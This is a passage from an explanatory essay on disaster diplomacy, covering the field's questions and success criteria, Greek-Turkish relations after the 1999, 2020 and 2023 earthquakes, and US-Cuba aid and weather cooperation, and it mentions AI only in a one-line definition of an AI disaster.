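# Disaster diplomacy: whether catastrophes reconcile rivals, and whether an AI disaster would

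## What disaster diplomacy research asks and how it judges success

Disaster diplomacy is the study of how and why disaster-related activities do and do not influence conflict and cooperation. These activities include prevention and warning before a disaster, relief during the emergency, and reconstruction afterwards. Researchers use the term without assuming that disasters reconcile enemies, although news reports usually use it to suggest that an earthquake or a flood will do so.

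The field took shape in 2000, when Kelman and Koukis edited a special section of the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*. Ilan Kelman later wrote the first book on the subject, *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012). The two editors' founding question was "Do natural disasters induce international cooperation amongst countries that have traditionally been 'enemies'?", and Kelman returned to it in *Acting on disaster diplomacy*. Earthquakes had struck Greece and Turkey within weeks of each other in 1999, and relations between the two old adversaries had warmed. The special section covered that case along with the hurricanes that threaten both Cuba and the United States and the southern African drought of 1991–92. In *Disaster*, a commentary on the three cases, Comfort (2000) noted that they belonged to different phases of a disaster. Tracking a hurricane across the Caribbean comes before any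 damage, Greek and Turkish rescue teams worked in the rubble, and southern Africa had croplands to replant.

### Which enemies, and which disasters

Kelman uses "enemies" broadly, for any states that do not cooperate diplomatically or politically, whether or not they fight each other. Researchers who use statistics need narrower definitions. They usually study dyads, or pairs of states, and class a dyad as a rivalry if the two states have a lasting hostile relationship and each expects further disputes with the other. Many measure hostility by counting militarized interstate disputes, which are recorded episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another.

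Researchers soon found the founding question too narrow. Kelman replaced "natural disasters" with "disaster-related activities", which made a shared flood warning system or a vaccination campaign as good a test as an earthquake. Researchers also began to study wars within states, especially after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami struck Indonesia and Sri Lanka, which both had separatist conflicts. Much of the work on violence now focuses on such wars. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (2019), a literature review, left out wars between states on the grounds that disasters are unlikely to cause them.

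Kelman's website, Disaster Diplomacy, also defines "disaster" broadly, including earthquakes, explosions, droughts, epidemics and gradual climate change. This definition would cover an AI disaster, meaning an AI system's failure, unauthorized action or misuse that seriously harms people, infrastructure or the economy but from which society can recover.

Many in the field avoid the phrase "natural disaster" because a hazard such as an earthquake becomes a disaster when it strikes a vulnerable society, and vulnerability has human causes. Kontar, Beer and colleagues (2018), in *Disaster-related Science Diplomacy*, list badly designed buildings and careless land-use planning among them. Comfort describes the event as, in most cases, only the trigger for political, social and economic decisions that have piled up over years. In the Middle East Institute's *Disaster Diplomacy for Asia and the Middle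 East* (2016), Kelman, JC Gaillard and Martina Klimesova go further and trace the root causes to power and politics. This matters for diplomacy because survivors who see a disaster this way have somebody to blame, often their own government, and a government under that pressure may want to get help from a neighbour or to start a quarrel with one.

### Why a disaster might reconcile enemies

One way a disaster might reconcile rivals is through public sympathy. People see a rival nation's dead and homeless, feel compassion and say so. A leader who had planned to stay hostile then faces audience costs, the loss of political support at home for acting against what the public has come to expect. Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011) make this argument in *Avalanches and Olive Branches*, but add that the public does not rally to cooperation where violence between the two communities is routine.

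Relief work also creates contact between officials who have never spoken, because they must agree on flights, border crossings and who searches where. They may stay in touch afterwards. It is less certain that contact between technicians will influence politicians. Cuban and American weather scientists collaborated for years under Fidel Castro, and Kelman (2014), in *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?*, thinks they most likely could because their governments did not know about it. Such contact saves lives, but it can hardly change the policy of a government that is unaware of it.

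A shared threat changes rivals' interests more than their feelings. Storms and fault lines cross borders, so each side gains from the other's measurements and warnings. Comfort argues that the gains from reducing a common risk may eventually outweigh older hostilities, but she expects cooperation without this scientific basis to fade after the emergency. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Bas and McLean (2021) draw on earlier studies to suggest that a disaster may also serve as a focal point, an obvious occasion for both sides to cooperate without having to explain the timing.

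Exhaustion could also plausibly push rivals to negotiate. War consumes money, fuel and people, and a disaster destroys the same things, so two sides that can no longer sustain the fighting may find talks attractive. Negotiation scholars call this a "ripe" moment. But a policy brief from the University of Denver (2021) reports that in civil wars, the more sudden disasters a country suffered in a year, the less likely its war was to end that year.

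### Why it might make them more hostile

Diversionary conflict is hostility abroad that a leader stirs up to draw attention from failure at home. After a disaster, a botched response would anger the public, and the leader would then pick a fight in the hope that citizens would rally behind the government. The evidence for the general theory comes mostly from problems other than disasters. *Rivalry and diversionary uses of force* (2004) found that high inflation made states more likely to start militarized disputes where a rivalry existed and less likely to start them where none did. On this account, a rival gives the leader a ready target. Critics answer that a rival can anticipate the danger and avoid confrontation. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force*, which examined rivals of the United States, found qualified support for that objection.

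Aid can start a quarrel over who receives it and who distributes it, and people who believe the other side got more than its share have a new grievance. The dissertation *Violent Eruptions* treats such perceived injustices as one source of opportunities for violent mobilization in civil conflicts. Governments also worry that signing an aid agreement with a rebel army implies recognizing it as an authority, and that foreign soldiers may deliver the relief. Mandel, a scholar of international affairs, described relief as haphazard and short-lived, with soldiers playing a growing part.

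The last danger is that one side takes advantage. A disaster leaves a country or an armed group weak for a time, and its enemy may prefer to attack then rather than face a recovered opponent later. Sawada's review of the theory sets this window of opportunity beside the opposite effect, in which losses leave the belligerents without the means to fight. Much therefore depends on whether the disaster damages both sides, which favours exhaustion, or only one, which favours attack.

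Canavan and Ide (2024), in *Contention, Cooperation, and Context*, reviewed the peer-reviewed studies published between 2000 and 2022. They found that 78% of the studies reported at least some effect of disasters on the risk of larger-scale political conflict, and 55% reported a higher risk. Among the mechanisms that could increase conflict, they found most support for relative deprivation (people's sense that they have less than they are due). Among those that could reduce it, they found most support for cooperation over disasters and shortage of resources. Ide, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *De-escalation and Diplomacy*, observe that most of the literature has looked for higher conflict risks. The 55% figure may partly reflect that focus.

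### What counts as success

Disagreements about disaster diplomacy are often about outcomes, because very different events are called cooperation. An offer of aid requires the least. A government can make one for its domestic audience and expect a refusal. The United States turned down offers from Cuba, Venezuela and Iran after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Accepting aid requires more, since the receiving government admits a need and perhaps lets a rival's aircraft land. A truce stops the fighting, possibly just long enough for relief convoys to get through, without settling the dispute.

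Rapprochement is a higher level of success, in which political steps towards warmer relations make a rivalry harder to continue. A settlement goes further and resolves what the parties were fighting over, though it takes years to know whether it will last.

Reaching one of these outcomes does not guarantee the next. In 2012 the United States, China, North Korea and others agreed that North Korea would receive food aid in return for progress in nuclear and missile talks. This would count as a success if the measure were agreements reached, but Kelman and Gaillard (2012), in *The failure of disaster diplomacy*, judged it a failure and added that every other case examined in detail had also failed.

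Their standard is explicit. In the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Disaster diplomacy in Aceh*, the same two researchers put six questions to each case:

- Did disaster-related activities influence diplomacy at all?
- Was the resulting diplomacy new?
- Was it legitimate, in the sense that the parties wanted closer relations and were not staging a public relations exercise?
- How long did it last?
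- Did it depend on how reconstruction went?
- Did it deal with long-standing problems such as livelihoods, development and political grievances?

The best-known cases fail the requirement that the diplomacy be new. Greece and Turkey had begun talking months before their earthquakes, so by this test the disasters did not produce the diplomacy. Kelman uses "pre-existing basis" for the talks, trade, cultural ties or secret contacts that were already moving rivals together before a disaster. A disaster is a catalyst if it speeds up or eases that process rather than starting it. He concludes that, in general, disaster-related activities can act as a catalyst in the short term (weeks and months) but matter little in the long term (years).

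Legitimacy is harder to establish than newness because it requires judging motives, and governments rarely admit that they want an excuse to abandon talks. Kelman and Gaillard concede that the question is often difficult to answer. At the time of writing, they had found no case in which the diplomacy depended on how reconstruction went.

Success can also be judged by other standards. In *Evaluating Interventions in History*, Stern and Druckman (2000) discuss the difficulties of evaluating deliberate attempts to resolve conflicts, such as mediation and economic sanctions, and the same difficulties apply to disaster diplomacy. The amount of violence is the obvious measure, but it can mislead, because some extremist attacks during the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s were a direct result of progress. The verdict also depends on the date of the assessment, since the Treaty of Versailles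 looked like peace in 1919. The winners and losers of a settlement may disagree about whether it succeeded. As one remedy, Stern and Druckman suggest using several criteria and reporting on each separately. For disaster diplomacy, this means reporting that aid was offered and accepted, or that a truce held for four months, before judging disaster diplomacy as a whole.

### What nobody can observe

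To credit a disaster with the peace agreement that follows it, researchers have to know what would have happened without the disaster, which they can't observe. The Indonesian government and the rebels in the province of Aceh opened negotiations two days before the tsunami of December 2004 and signed a peace deal the next August. Earlier attempts had failed, which suggests that the tsunami helped, but the two sides were already talking and might have reached a deal without it. Kelman concludes that we will never know whether they would have.

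A disaster's contribution is harder to establish for outcomes higher up the scale, which are the ones people care about most. An offer of aid made the day after an earthquake is plainly connected to the earthquake. But when a settlement has held for five years, elections, leaders' deaths, trade disputes or even another earthquake during that time may explain why.

Researchers can compare rivalries struck by disasters with rivalries that were not, which would isolate the effect of disasters if they struck states at random. Much of the literature treats them roughly that way, as outside shocks unrelated to the politics of a particular rivalry. In *Disaster diplomacy*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Reinhardt and Lutmar (2022) start from the contrary view that disasters are products of society, and explore whether disasters and conflict have common causes. For example, a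 government that spends heavily on its army and neglects building inspections may well have deadlier earthquakes and more border clashes than its neighbours, even if the earthquakes cause none of the clashes. Measuring the strength of the tremor instead of the number of deaths removes part of this difficulty, but earthquakes still don't strike at random, because some states lie on fault lines and others do not.

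Another substitute is process tracing, in which a researcher spells out the steps a cause should produce and checks whether they occurred in that order. If public sympathy reconciled two states, newspapers should show compassion before leaders change course. If exhaustion reconciled them, commanders should know they are short of men and money. If leaders moved first, that counts against the sympathy explanation, even if the public became sympathetic afterwards.

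Selection bias is the other standing problem. Stern and Druckman point out that successful mediations get wide publicity while many failures stay hidden, so even a fair sample of the known cases leans towards success. The same bias affects disasters, because people remember the ones that were followed by reconciliation, and few record the ones after which hostile governments went on as before. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will therefore overestimate how much disasters help to make peace.

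This bias weakens some conclusions more than others. If the remembered cases lean towards apparent success and still include no clear example of a disaster starting a reconciliation from nothing, a fairer sample would probably not include many. Secrecy complicates the matter because, until an archive opens or a negotiator publishes memoirs, a disaster can seem to have started talks that were already under way. Kelman acknowledges that unexplored archives could also hold a real counterexample. Large statistical samples depend less on which cases are famous, but their data also have limits, which quantitative researchers rarely admit openly, according to the publisher's description of Kelman's book.

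## Greece and Turkey from the 1999 earthquakes to today

Greece and Turkey were the founding case of disaster diplomacy, and later earthquakes have tested it again. Large earthquakes struck Turkey in August 1999, October 2020 and February 2023, each within months of a serious quarrel between the two governments. An advantage of studying the same two countries each time, rather than different pairs of rivals, is that the geography, the disputes and the memory of past wars stay much the same.

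Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952, but they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974 and over the Aegean Sea in 1976, 1987 and 1996 (Koukis, Kelman and Ganapati, *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction*, 2016). Turkey sent troops to Cyprus in 1974 after a coup that the military junta in Athens supported, and Greek and Turkish Cypriots have lived in separate parts of the island since. In the Aegean, the two governments disagree about airspace, the ownership of some islets, the continental shelf (the seabed whose resources a coastal state may exploit) and territorial waters. Greece claims the right to extend its waters from six nautical miles to twelve, and in 1995 the Turkish parliament declared that doing so would be a cause of war.

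The 1996 crisis began when a Turkish cargo ship ran aground near two uninhabited islets, which Greeks call Imia and Turks call Kardak. A Greek mayor raised his country's flag there, Turkish journalists replaced it with their own, and Greece landed soldiers. The two fleets came close to fighting before the United States intervened.

### The events of 1999

Greece and Turkey began 1999 with another crisis. On 15 February Turkish agents in Nairobi seized Abdullah Öcalan as he left the Greek embassy compound. Öcalan led the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group at war with the Turkish state, and many Turks took his presence at the embassy as proof that Greece was backing the PKK. Three Greek ministers had to resign, and according to the online magazine IPS Journal, war seemed possible. James Ker-Lindsay writes in *Crisis and conciliation*, his book on that year, that relations were at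 their lowest since the summer of 1974.

The foreign minister, Theodoros Pangalos, was among the ministers who lost their posts. His successor, George Papandreou, wanted better relations with Turkey. The political scientist Dimitris Keridis considers Papandreou's appointment critical, as Drosopoulos (2023) reports in *Greece and Turkey, disaster diplomacy*.

In March NATO began air strikes on Serbia over Kosovo. Many Greeks demonstrated against the bombing, but the war also gave Athens and Ankara a reason to talk, because it threatened to destabilise the Balkans, where both governments opposed any change of borders and supported minority rights. Papandreou and his Turkish counterpart, İsmail Cem, exchanged letters in May and June and set up a working group on tourism, the environment, illegal immigration, organised crime and terrorism. Officials began cautious discussions in July, according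 to AIM Press' *Greek-Turkish Amazing Rapprochement*. That summer Papandreou also said that members of Greece's Muslim minority were free to call themselves Turks. The Turkish press praised him for this, but it caused him trouble at home.

The magnitude 7.4 earthquake of 17 August devastated the area around Izmit in north-western Turkey. Koukis and colleagues put the dead at more than 17,000, and some accounts give far higher figures. Three Greek military transport planes landed in Istanbul the following afternoon with people and supplies, and Greek rescuers pulled a Turkish boy from the rubble. On 7 September a weaker earthquake killed 143 people in Athens. Turkey sent a search-and-rescue team the next day in thanks for the Greek help in August, RFE/RL reported at the time.

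At their Helsinki summit in December, European Union leaders accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership. Greece, which had blocked this for years, withdrew its veto.

### Did the earthquake cause the thaw?

High-level diplomacy between Greece and Turkey preceded the 1999 earthquakes. Ker-Lindsay (2000) showed this in *Greek-Turkish rapprochement*, an early challenge to press accounts of 1999, which often credit the earthquakes with the reconciliation. He accepted that the earthquakes had a "multiplying and legitimising effect", meaning that they advanced the policy and made it acceptable to the public. Koukis and colleagues agree, and note that some researchers date the improvement to as early as 1996, when peace initiatives followed the crisis over the islets.

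Eugenia Vathakou, who interviewed more than 20 Greek and Turkish politicians, diplomats, journalists and activists, makes the fullest case for the opposite view. In *The Emergence of a Greek-Turkish Cooperation System* (2007), she calls the earthquake a "butterfly effect", an accident that set off a chain of changes nobody had planned. She draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw society as a set of systems, such as the media, politics and civil society, each of which interprets events only by its own standards. The media, for example, judge an event by whether it is news.

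She applies this to the events of August 1999. Greek municipalities, unions and charities began collecting food, money and blood for their own reasons, without consulting the foreign ministry. Stelios Berberakis, who reported from Athens for the Turkish newspaper *Sabah*, read a junior Greek reporter's article on the sudden change in Greek attitudes and went to the hospitals to photograph people giving blood. *Sabah* put the Greek collections on its front page on 21 August. Two days later another Turkish paper, *Hürriyet*, printed its thanks in Greek. Greek papers then reported the Turkish reaction, which gave Turkish papers another story. The editors ran these items because they were surprising, and aid workers went to Turkey because relief was their job. All this activity pushed the two countries toward reconciliation, whether or not anyone involved wanted it.

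Vathakou also has good evidence that the Greek government did not direct the public response. Officials did not encourage citizens to contribute until 24 August, a week after the earthquake, and by then Greeks had already gathered tons of supplies. Fotis Xydas, the Greek consul-general in Istanbul, told her that Greek agencies competed to appear on television. He said Turkish officials were dazed at first and suspected a purpose behind the friendliness.

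Still, a spontaneous public response may not have produced the diplomacy that followed, and her own material supports both views. Greece and Turkey signed nine agreements on tourism, the environment, security and other subjects, but she reports that talks on them had started after the Kosovo crisis in the spring. Turkey's ambassador in Athens told her that something had begun on a narrow road and the earthquake had moved it onto an avenue. Even the journalists who first wrote about the new mood had attended Greek-Turkish workshops between 1996 and 1999.

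The earthquake probably mattered more to the decision at Helsinki than to the working group. Greeks regarded the veto as a stronghold in their contest with Turkey, and any government that gave it up risked a backlash. Vathakou found that senior foreign ministry officials saw the public's sympathy as a chance to change the policy. The timing fits this explanation, since newspapers had expressed compassion almost four months before Greece gave up the veto. In the case of the working group, ministers acted before that sympathy appeared.

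Part of the Greek government had wanted to change its policy on Turkey for some time before the earthquake, and Turkey's supporters within the EU renewed their pressure after it. The disaster most likely reduced the public backlash the government would face for a decision that some ministers already favoured. If so, it was a catalyst, but an important one, because a government can put off an unpopular decision for years.

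Some explanations of the improvement in relations barely depend on the earthquakes. Uzuner (2025), in *Eastern Mediterranean and Limits of Disaster Diplomacy in Greek-Turkish Relations*, attributes much of it to the Öcalan affair, which embarrassed the nationalists in the Greek governing party and gave the prime minister, Costas Simitis, a reason to repair the country's reputation. On this view, the turning point came in February, when relations were at their worst that year. This explanation fits the letters of May and June well, but it is weaker at explaining why, as one Greek mayor told Vathakou, his colleagues found the courage to visit Turkey only after the earthquake.

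Diplomatic Courier's *A friend in need temporarily* reports Ilan Kelman's view that public enthusiasm could also have undermined the talks, because the press and the public came to expect a permanent change and demanded quick results. The outcome at Helsinki suggests that this pressure did little damage, if any. But negotiators had reason to worry, because a failure after so much publicity would have been harder to conceal than the failure of a little-known working group on tourism.

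### What joint disaster work achieved

If disasters can reconcile states, cooperation on preparing for them might do so too, and more steadily. Koukis, Kelman and Ganapati examined this possibility for Greece and Turkey in a 2016 study, following their *Analysing Greek-Turkish disaster-related cooperation* (2010). Before 1999 the two countries worked together on disasters mainly through multilateral bodies. Afterwards they started a good deal of bilateral work.

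The most visible product was a joint response unit. The UN General Assembly adopted a Greek-Turkish resolution on the unit in November 1999, and the two governments signed a protocol in November 2001. Each country contributes a team of 40 people, supervised by a committee with five members from each side. The teams stay at their home bases and come together for training or an emergency. The unit did not hold its first live exercise until December 2010, eleven years after the resolution, when 15 Greek and 10 Turkish rescuers practised in the rubble of an Athens factory.

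Other projects ran into the disputes they might have eased. Both countries offered to run a tsunami warning centre for the eastern Mediterranean, but neither shared live readings from its tide gauges, and they still disagreed about whose waters a system in the Aegean would cover. In 2005 and 2006, the river that forms their land border (the Evros in Greek, the Meriç in Turkish) had its worst floods in over 50 years. The EU had approved money in 2003 for a programme that could have included flood protection, but the programme had fallen through by 2006. The Greek foreign minister said this was because Turkey had reservations about the term "cross-border" and Greece would not redefine it.

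Local officials did better in November 2007. The Greek and Turkish prefects met every day while their teams reinforced the riverbanks, and they saved the Greek village of Nea Vissa. This was the first time teams from the two countries had worked together on the river.

Koukis and colleagues conclude that most of this disaster work developed separately from the wider rapprochement and had no significant influence on it. They add that wider relations no longer affected the earthquake and tsunami projects either, which is harder to reconcile with the tide gauges and the border programme, where politics clearly limited the work. The study contains no example of disaster work removing a political obstacle, so any influence seems to have run from politics to disaster preparation.

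### A decade of agreements, then decline

The thaw lasted much longer than the few months in which disaster diplomacy usually has an effect. Greece and Turkey signed 19 bilateral agreements before 1999, ten of them in the 1920s and 1930s. In the ten years after 1999 they signed dozens more and adopted 24 confidence-building measures. Trade grew about sixfold between 1998 and 2008, to €3.6 billion. New parties took power in both countries without reversing the rapprochement. When a Greek pilot died in 2006 while intercepting a Turkish military aircraft, the two foreign ministers agreed not to let his death disrupt relations.

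The high point came in May 2010, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then Turkey's prime minister, visited Athens with ten ministers and more than 100 business people. The two governments signed 21 agreements and launched the High-Level Cooperation Council, a regular joint meeting of their leaders and ministers.

The 21 agreements covered matters such as education, energy, tourism and transport, but none dealt with the territorial disputes. The best chance of a settlement had been in Cyprus, where Turkey accepted a UN plan to reunify the island, but Greek Cypriot voters rejected it in 2004. By Kelman and Gaillard's standards for such cases, the record is mixed. The diplomacy was sincere and lasted for years, but it was not new and did not resolve the long-standing problems.

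The thaw probably lasted because Turkey wanted to join the EU and needed Greek consent. Yildiz (2020), in *Disaster Diplomacy Will Not Reconcile Turkey and Greece*, argues that good relations with Greece lost priority as Turkey gradually gave up on membership and turned to an independent, more interventionist foreign policy. Uzuner also blames obstruction within the EU, where Cyprus and France blocked parts of the accession talks. If this is right, Turkey's interest in membership made the opening of 1999 possible and determined how long it lasted, and the memory of the earthquakes was not enough to sustain it without that interest.

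Gas under the eastern Mediterranean gave Greece and Turkey more to fight over. In 2019 Greece formed an energy forum with Cyprus, Egypt and Israel that left Turkey out. The same year, Turkey agreed a maritime boundary with Libya that Greece regards as violating its sovereignty off Crete. According to the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Turkey opened its land border in February 2020 so that migrants could cross into Greece, and Greece sealed its side with troops. Turkey then sent a research vessel, the *Oruç Reis*, under naval protection to look for oil and gas in disputed waters. Greek and Turkish warships confronted each other that year.

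### The earthquake of October 2020

On 30 October 2020 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck Turkey's Aegean coast and killed more than 100 people. At first the two governments responded much as they had in 1999, though on a smaller scale. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, made a rare call to Erdoğan, by then president, and both men posted messages of solidarity. The American national security adviser praised the two countries for putting their differences aside.

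A couple of days after the call, Turkey announced it was extending the mission of the *Oruç Reis*. In an article published on 6 November, Yildiz predicted that goodwill would not lead to a thaw because relations were not already improving. He also pointed out that Turkey needed less from Greece than it had in 1999, when it was far more worried about the PKK.

His prediction held for the following months. The leaders did meet for lunch in Istanbul in March 2022, in an optimistic mood, according to ICDS (2023), an Estonian research centre. But this was sixteen months after the earthquake and less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the United States was urging its allies to set their quarrels aside, so the invasion is a much more plausible reason for the lunch than the earthquake.

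### The earthquakes of February 2023

The good mood of March 2022 lasted about two months. In May Mitsotakis asked the US Congress to keep the stability of the eastern Mediterranean in mind when deciding on arms sales, which listeners understood as a reference to Turkey. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Erdoğan said on television that Mitsotakis no longer existed for him and that he would never agree to meet him again. He repeatedly warned that Turkish forces might come suddenly one night. In December he said a new Turkish missile could reach Athens.

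That same month, Anna-Maria Boura, who ran Mitsotakis's diplomatic office, and İbrahim Kalın, Erdoğan's chief foreign policy adviser, met in Brussels at Germany's mission to the EU, with the German chancellor's adviser present. According to Pagenews (2022), neither side had announced the meeting because they wanted to avoid raising public expectations. *Brussels hosts secret meeting of representatives of Greece and Turkiye* (Report, 2022) describes the two sides as sounding out each other's intentions. The secrecy suggests that they shared Kelman's worry about 1999, whether they got it from him or reached it themselves.

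Seven weeks later, on 6 February 2023, earthquakes in south-eastern Turkey killed more than 50,000 people. Greece sent 25 specialist rescuers the same day and had delivered 90 tons of aid by 10 February. Erdoğan took a call from Mitsotakis, and within about a week the Greek foreign minister, Nikos Dendias, toured the ruins with his Turkish counterpart, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu. After two trains collided at Tempi in Greece on 28 February, killing 57 people, Çavuşoğlu was the first foreign minister to call Dendias with condolences, according to the Greek Foreign Ministry's record of Dendias's statement.

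The public response was as warm as in 1999, although people now knew how that earlier friendship had ended. In Thessaloniki, Drosopoulos met a student who came every day to sort donations but did not mention it online. She hoped to become a diplomat and feared that a pro-Turkish reputation might hurt her career. Another volunteer expected good relations to last only the few months that people would remember the aid.

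After about twenty days of secret talks, the two foreign ministries announced in March that Ankara would support Greece's bid for a seat on the UN Security Council and Athens would back a Turkish candidacy in return, Greek officials told the news agency AMNA (*Greek and Turkish foreign ministries held secret talks for several weeks*). Officials also discussed how to revive the "positive agenda", a list of 25 economic and commercial topics that avoided the territorial disputes. Some thought this agenda was the least painful place to start, according to OT's *Fragogiannis Cavusoglu talked about it in Doha* (2023).

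Erdoğan and Mitsotakis met at a NATO summit in July, after each had won re-election. On 7 December Erdoğan travelled to Athens, where the two governments revived the High-Level Cooperation Council after a seven-year gap and signed the Athens Declaration. They agreed in the declaration to reduce tension in the Aegean and the eastern Mediterranean and to establish a basis for dialogue. The Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, credits the thaw to the earthquakes and to the wildfires and floods that hit Greece later in the year, and then to the end of two election campaigns and the appointment of pragmatic foreign ministers.

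### Relations in 2026

The thaw lasted longer than the volunteer's few months, but it has not settled the disputes. Before Mitsotakis visited Ankara in February 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Greek and Turkish leaders to hold talks in Ankara to ease tensions* (2026) that tensions were rising and that nobody expected progress on the contentious issues. Greek officials had recently restated their right to twelve-mile territorial waters. For seven years, Turkey had rejected reunifying Cyprus under a federal system and proposed two states instead. The leaders made deals in fields including investment, shipping, health and disaster management, according to 24 Chasa's *Мицотакис и Ердоган подписаха 7 ключови споразумения в Анкара*. During the visit, Mitsotakis asked for an end to threats between the two countries.

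A quarrel in November showed how much of the rivalry remained. On the 6th, Greece authorised a French ship, the *Abeille Marengo*, to survey the seabed for an electricity cable to Cyprus. Turkey replied the same day that part of the route crossed its continental shelf and that it had not consented (Dnews, *Με διπλή αντι-NAVTEX απαντά η Τουρκία σε Ελλάδα και Κύπρο*). The ship sailed on the 10th. Turkey then issued another notice, claiming that it had consented after all (Ta Nea, *Τουρκία*, 2026). Greece declared this notice void and denied that anyone had asked Turkey for a permit (Newsbomb, *Η Αθήνα απαντά στην Άγκυρα με αντι-NAVTEX*, 2026).

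Research ships in disputed waters had brought the two countries close to war in 1976 and 1987 and to a naval stand-off in 2020. In 2026 a similar voyage led only to an exchange of radio messages, at least in its first days, although the Greek navy was in the area and Turkey was holding an exercise. Ankara claimed to have approved the survey, which let it assert its rights without stopping the ship. On 28 November Erdoğan received the Greek president, Konstantinos Tassoulas, in Istanbul and said he had no reservations about making the Aegean a "sea of peace", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan meets Greek counterpart, discusses bilateral ties, Aegean issues* (2026). Erdoğan had proposed the meeting after Tassoulas told him of a private trip to the city. The two governments were still managing their rivalry through regular contact, as they had in the 2000s, but had not agreed on where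 their waters end.

### Three earthquakes compared

| Disaster | Deaths | Relations in the months before | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and September 1999 | More than 17,000 in Turkey, 143 in Greece | Crisis in February, then letters and talks from May to July | Greece lifts its EU veto in December; thaw of more than a decade |
| October 2020 | More than 100 | Naval stand-off | Condolences; Turkey extends its survey within days |
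| February 2023 | More than 50,000 | Threats in public, one secret meeting in December | Talks within weeks; Athens Declaration in December |

The comparison fits the idea that a disaster can speed up a reconciliation but not start one. Goodwill led to progress in 1999, when officials were already talking, but not in 2020, when relations were getting worse. The 2023 case fits less well. Anyone who had applied Yildiz's test to the public record that January would have predicted another failure, because they would have found threats, a president who refused to speak to his neighbour, and no positive trend.

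The Brussels meeting makes the 2023 thaw consistent with the rule, but only barely. It was a single conversation about whether to resume contact, far less than the working group of 1999. Some contact had also preceded the 2020 earthquake. Newsit's *Κυριάκος Μητσοτάκης* reports that Mitsotakis and Erdoğan met in London in December 2019 and agreed to continue discussing confidence-building measures. Hostile neighbours nearly always have some channel open, so researchers can usually find a pre-existing basis after a thaw, and can dismiss the same sort of contact as too weak after a failure. To make the rule testable, they would have to say beforehand how much contact counts. Until they do, the best description of 2023 is that the earthquake greatly accelerated a very tentative approach, with help from two elections.

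The death tolls would explain the results about as well as the trend in relations does. The two disasters that preceded a thaw killed tens of thousands of people, and the one that did not killed just over a hundred. A disaster as large as the one in 1999 might have moved even the governments of 2020, and a small earthquake in February 2023 might have brought only another courtesy phone call. In 2020 the worst trend coincided with the smallest disaster, so these three cases cannot show which of them kept the rivals apart.

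## The first case studies, 2000 to 2005: aid offered, accepted and refused

Conditions for disaster diplomacy were favourable in Greece and Turkey because ministers in both countries already wanted to talk. Researchers soon tested the idea on harder cases: Cuba and the United States, Ethiopia and Eritrea, Iran and the United States, and India and Pakistan. In each pair, one government offered the other help during a disaster. Iran, India and Pakistan accepted some of it, but none of the rivalries ended as a result.

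### Cuba and the United States

Michael Glantz, an American political scientist who worked on climate, wrote the Cuban study for the special section of 2000. It dealt mainly with the long collaboration between Cuban and American weather and climate scientists, and with a drought that struck eastern Cuba in 1998. The UN World Food Program appealed for $20.5 million in drought aid, and the US government said it would consider paying up to a third. Fidel Castro refused to take anything from a government that had waged economic "war" on Cuba for 40 years. He said accepting would be against Cuba's "honor", according to CNN's *U.S. disappointed Cuba rejects drought aid* (1998).

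Castro had given the same answer in 1963, after Hurricane Flora stalled over Cuba for four days and destroyed half of the sugar, tobacco and food crops. The US government gave no aid itself but let the American Red Cross offer supplies. Castro called the offer "cynical and reprehensible" and told the Americans to end their embargo instead, as LeoGrande and Jiménez recount in *Disaster, Disease, and Environmental Degradation* (2012).

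During that same storm, a Cuban military weather observatory sent maps and helicopter observations to the US Weather Bureau in Miami. Only a year earlier, the missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war. José Rubiera, Cuba's chief forecaster for many years, told Gail Reed in *Weathering US–Cuba Political Storms* that he has copies of the messages. He says the exchange of weather data has never stopped.

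Both countries needed the data. In 1994 American broadcasters placed the centre of Tropical Storm Gordon too far north. A Cuban station had located it correctly, but its report arrived late because the Cubans had to send it by telex. The Americans later shared satellite equipment with them. Cuba had stopped American research planes from flying through its airspace into hurricanes after the failed US-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, but it allowed them again from 1966. For decades it was the US State Department and Air Force that kept military planes from joining the two civilian ones. In 2003 the director of the National Hurricane Center persuaded the State Department to let them join.

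The flights needed permission from both sides, so they can't be explained the way Kelman explains the scientists' collaboration, by the governments not knowing about it. LeoGrande and Jiménez have a better explanation: forecasting involves a few professionals, benefits both countries and attracts so little attention that it does politicians almost no harm. Foreign Policy Blogs (2009) pointed out that one part of the US Commerce Department fined people for buying Cuban cigars while another exchanged storm data with Cuba.

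Disaster relief produced one lasting result, a food trade between the United States and Cuba that neither government had planned. After Hurricane Michelle did $2.8 billion of damage in November 2001, the US government offered to send an assessment team and perhaps aid through private groups. Cuba politely declined and asked to buy food instead. American law already exempted food from the embargo, so diplomats soon agreed on terms for what both sides called a one-time purchase. By 2010 Cuba was buying more than $300 million of American food a year.

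An effect that lasts this long counts against the rule that the effects of disasters fade within months. But political relations got worse while the trade grew. President George W. Bush wanted regime change in Cuba, and in 2004 the Cuban foreign ministry dismissed another offer of hurricane aid as "cynical and hypocritical".

In 2005 the two countries switched roles. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans at the end of August, Cuba offered to send more than a thousand doctors. Newman (2005) reported in *Castro and Chavez's Offers of Help* that Castro named the team after Henry Reeve, an American who had fought for Cuban independence from Spain. The US government declined, saying the doctors were not needed. According to the European Commission, the US formally asked the European Union on 4 September for blankets, emergency medical kits and 500,000 food rations.

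Seven weeks later Hurricane Wilma hit Cuba, and this time Castro agreed to receive an American assessment team. He wanted the visit to include talks on regional cooperation in disasters. The State Department said the Cubans were trying to put on a "political show", and the team never went.

The United States and Cuba restored diplomatic relations in 2015, after secret talks in which prisoners were a main subject. Their weather services signed a formal agreement the following year. Then relations worsened again, the US consulate in Havana closed, and a young Cuban forecaster could not attend a hurricane workshop in Florida. Half a century of scientific work had done little to change relations between the governments, yet those relations still determined how the scientists could work together.

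### Ethiopia and Eritrea

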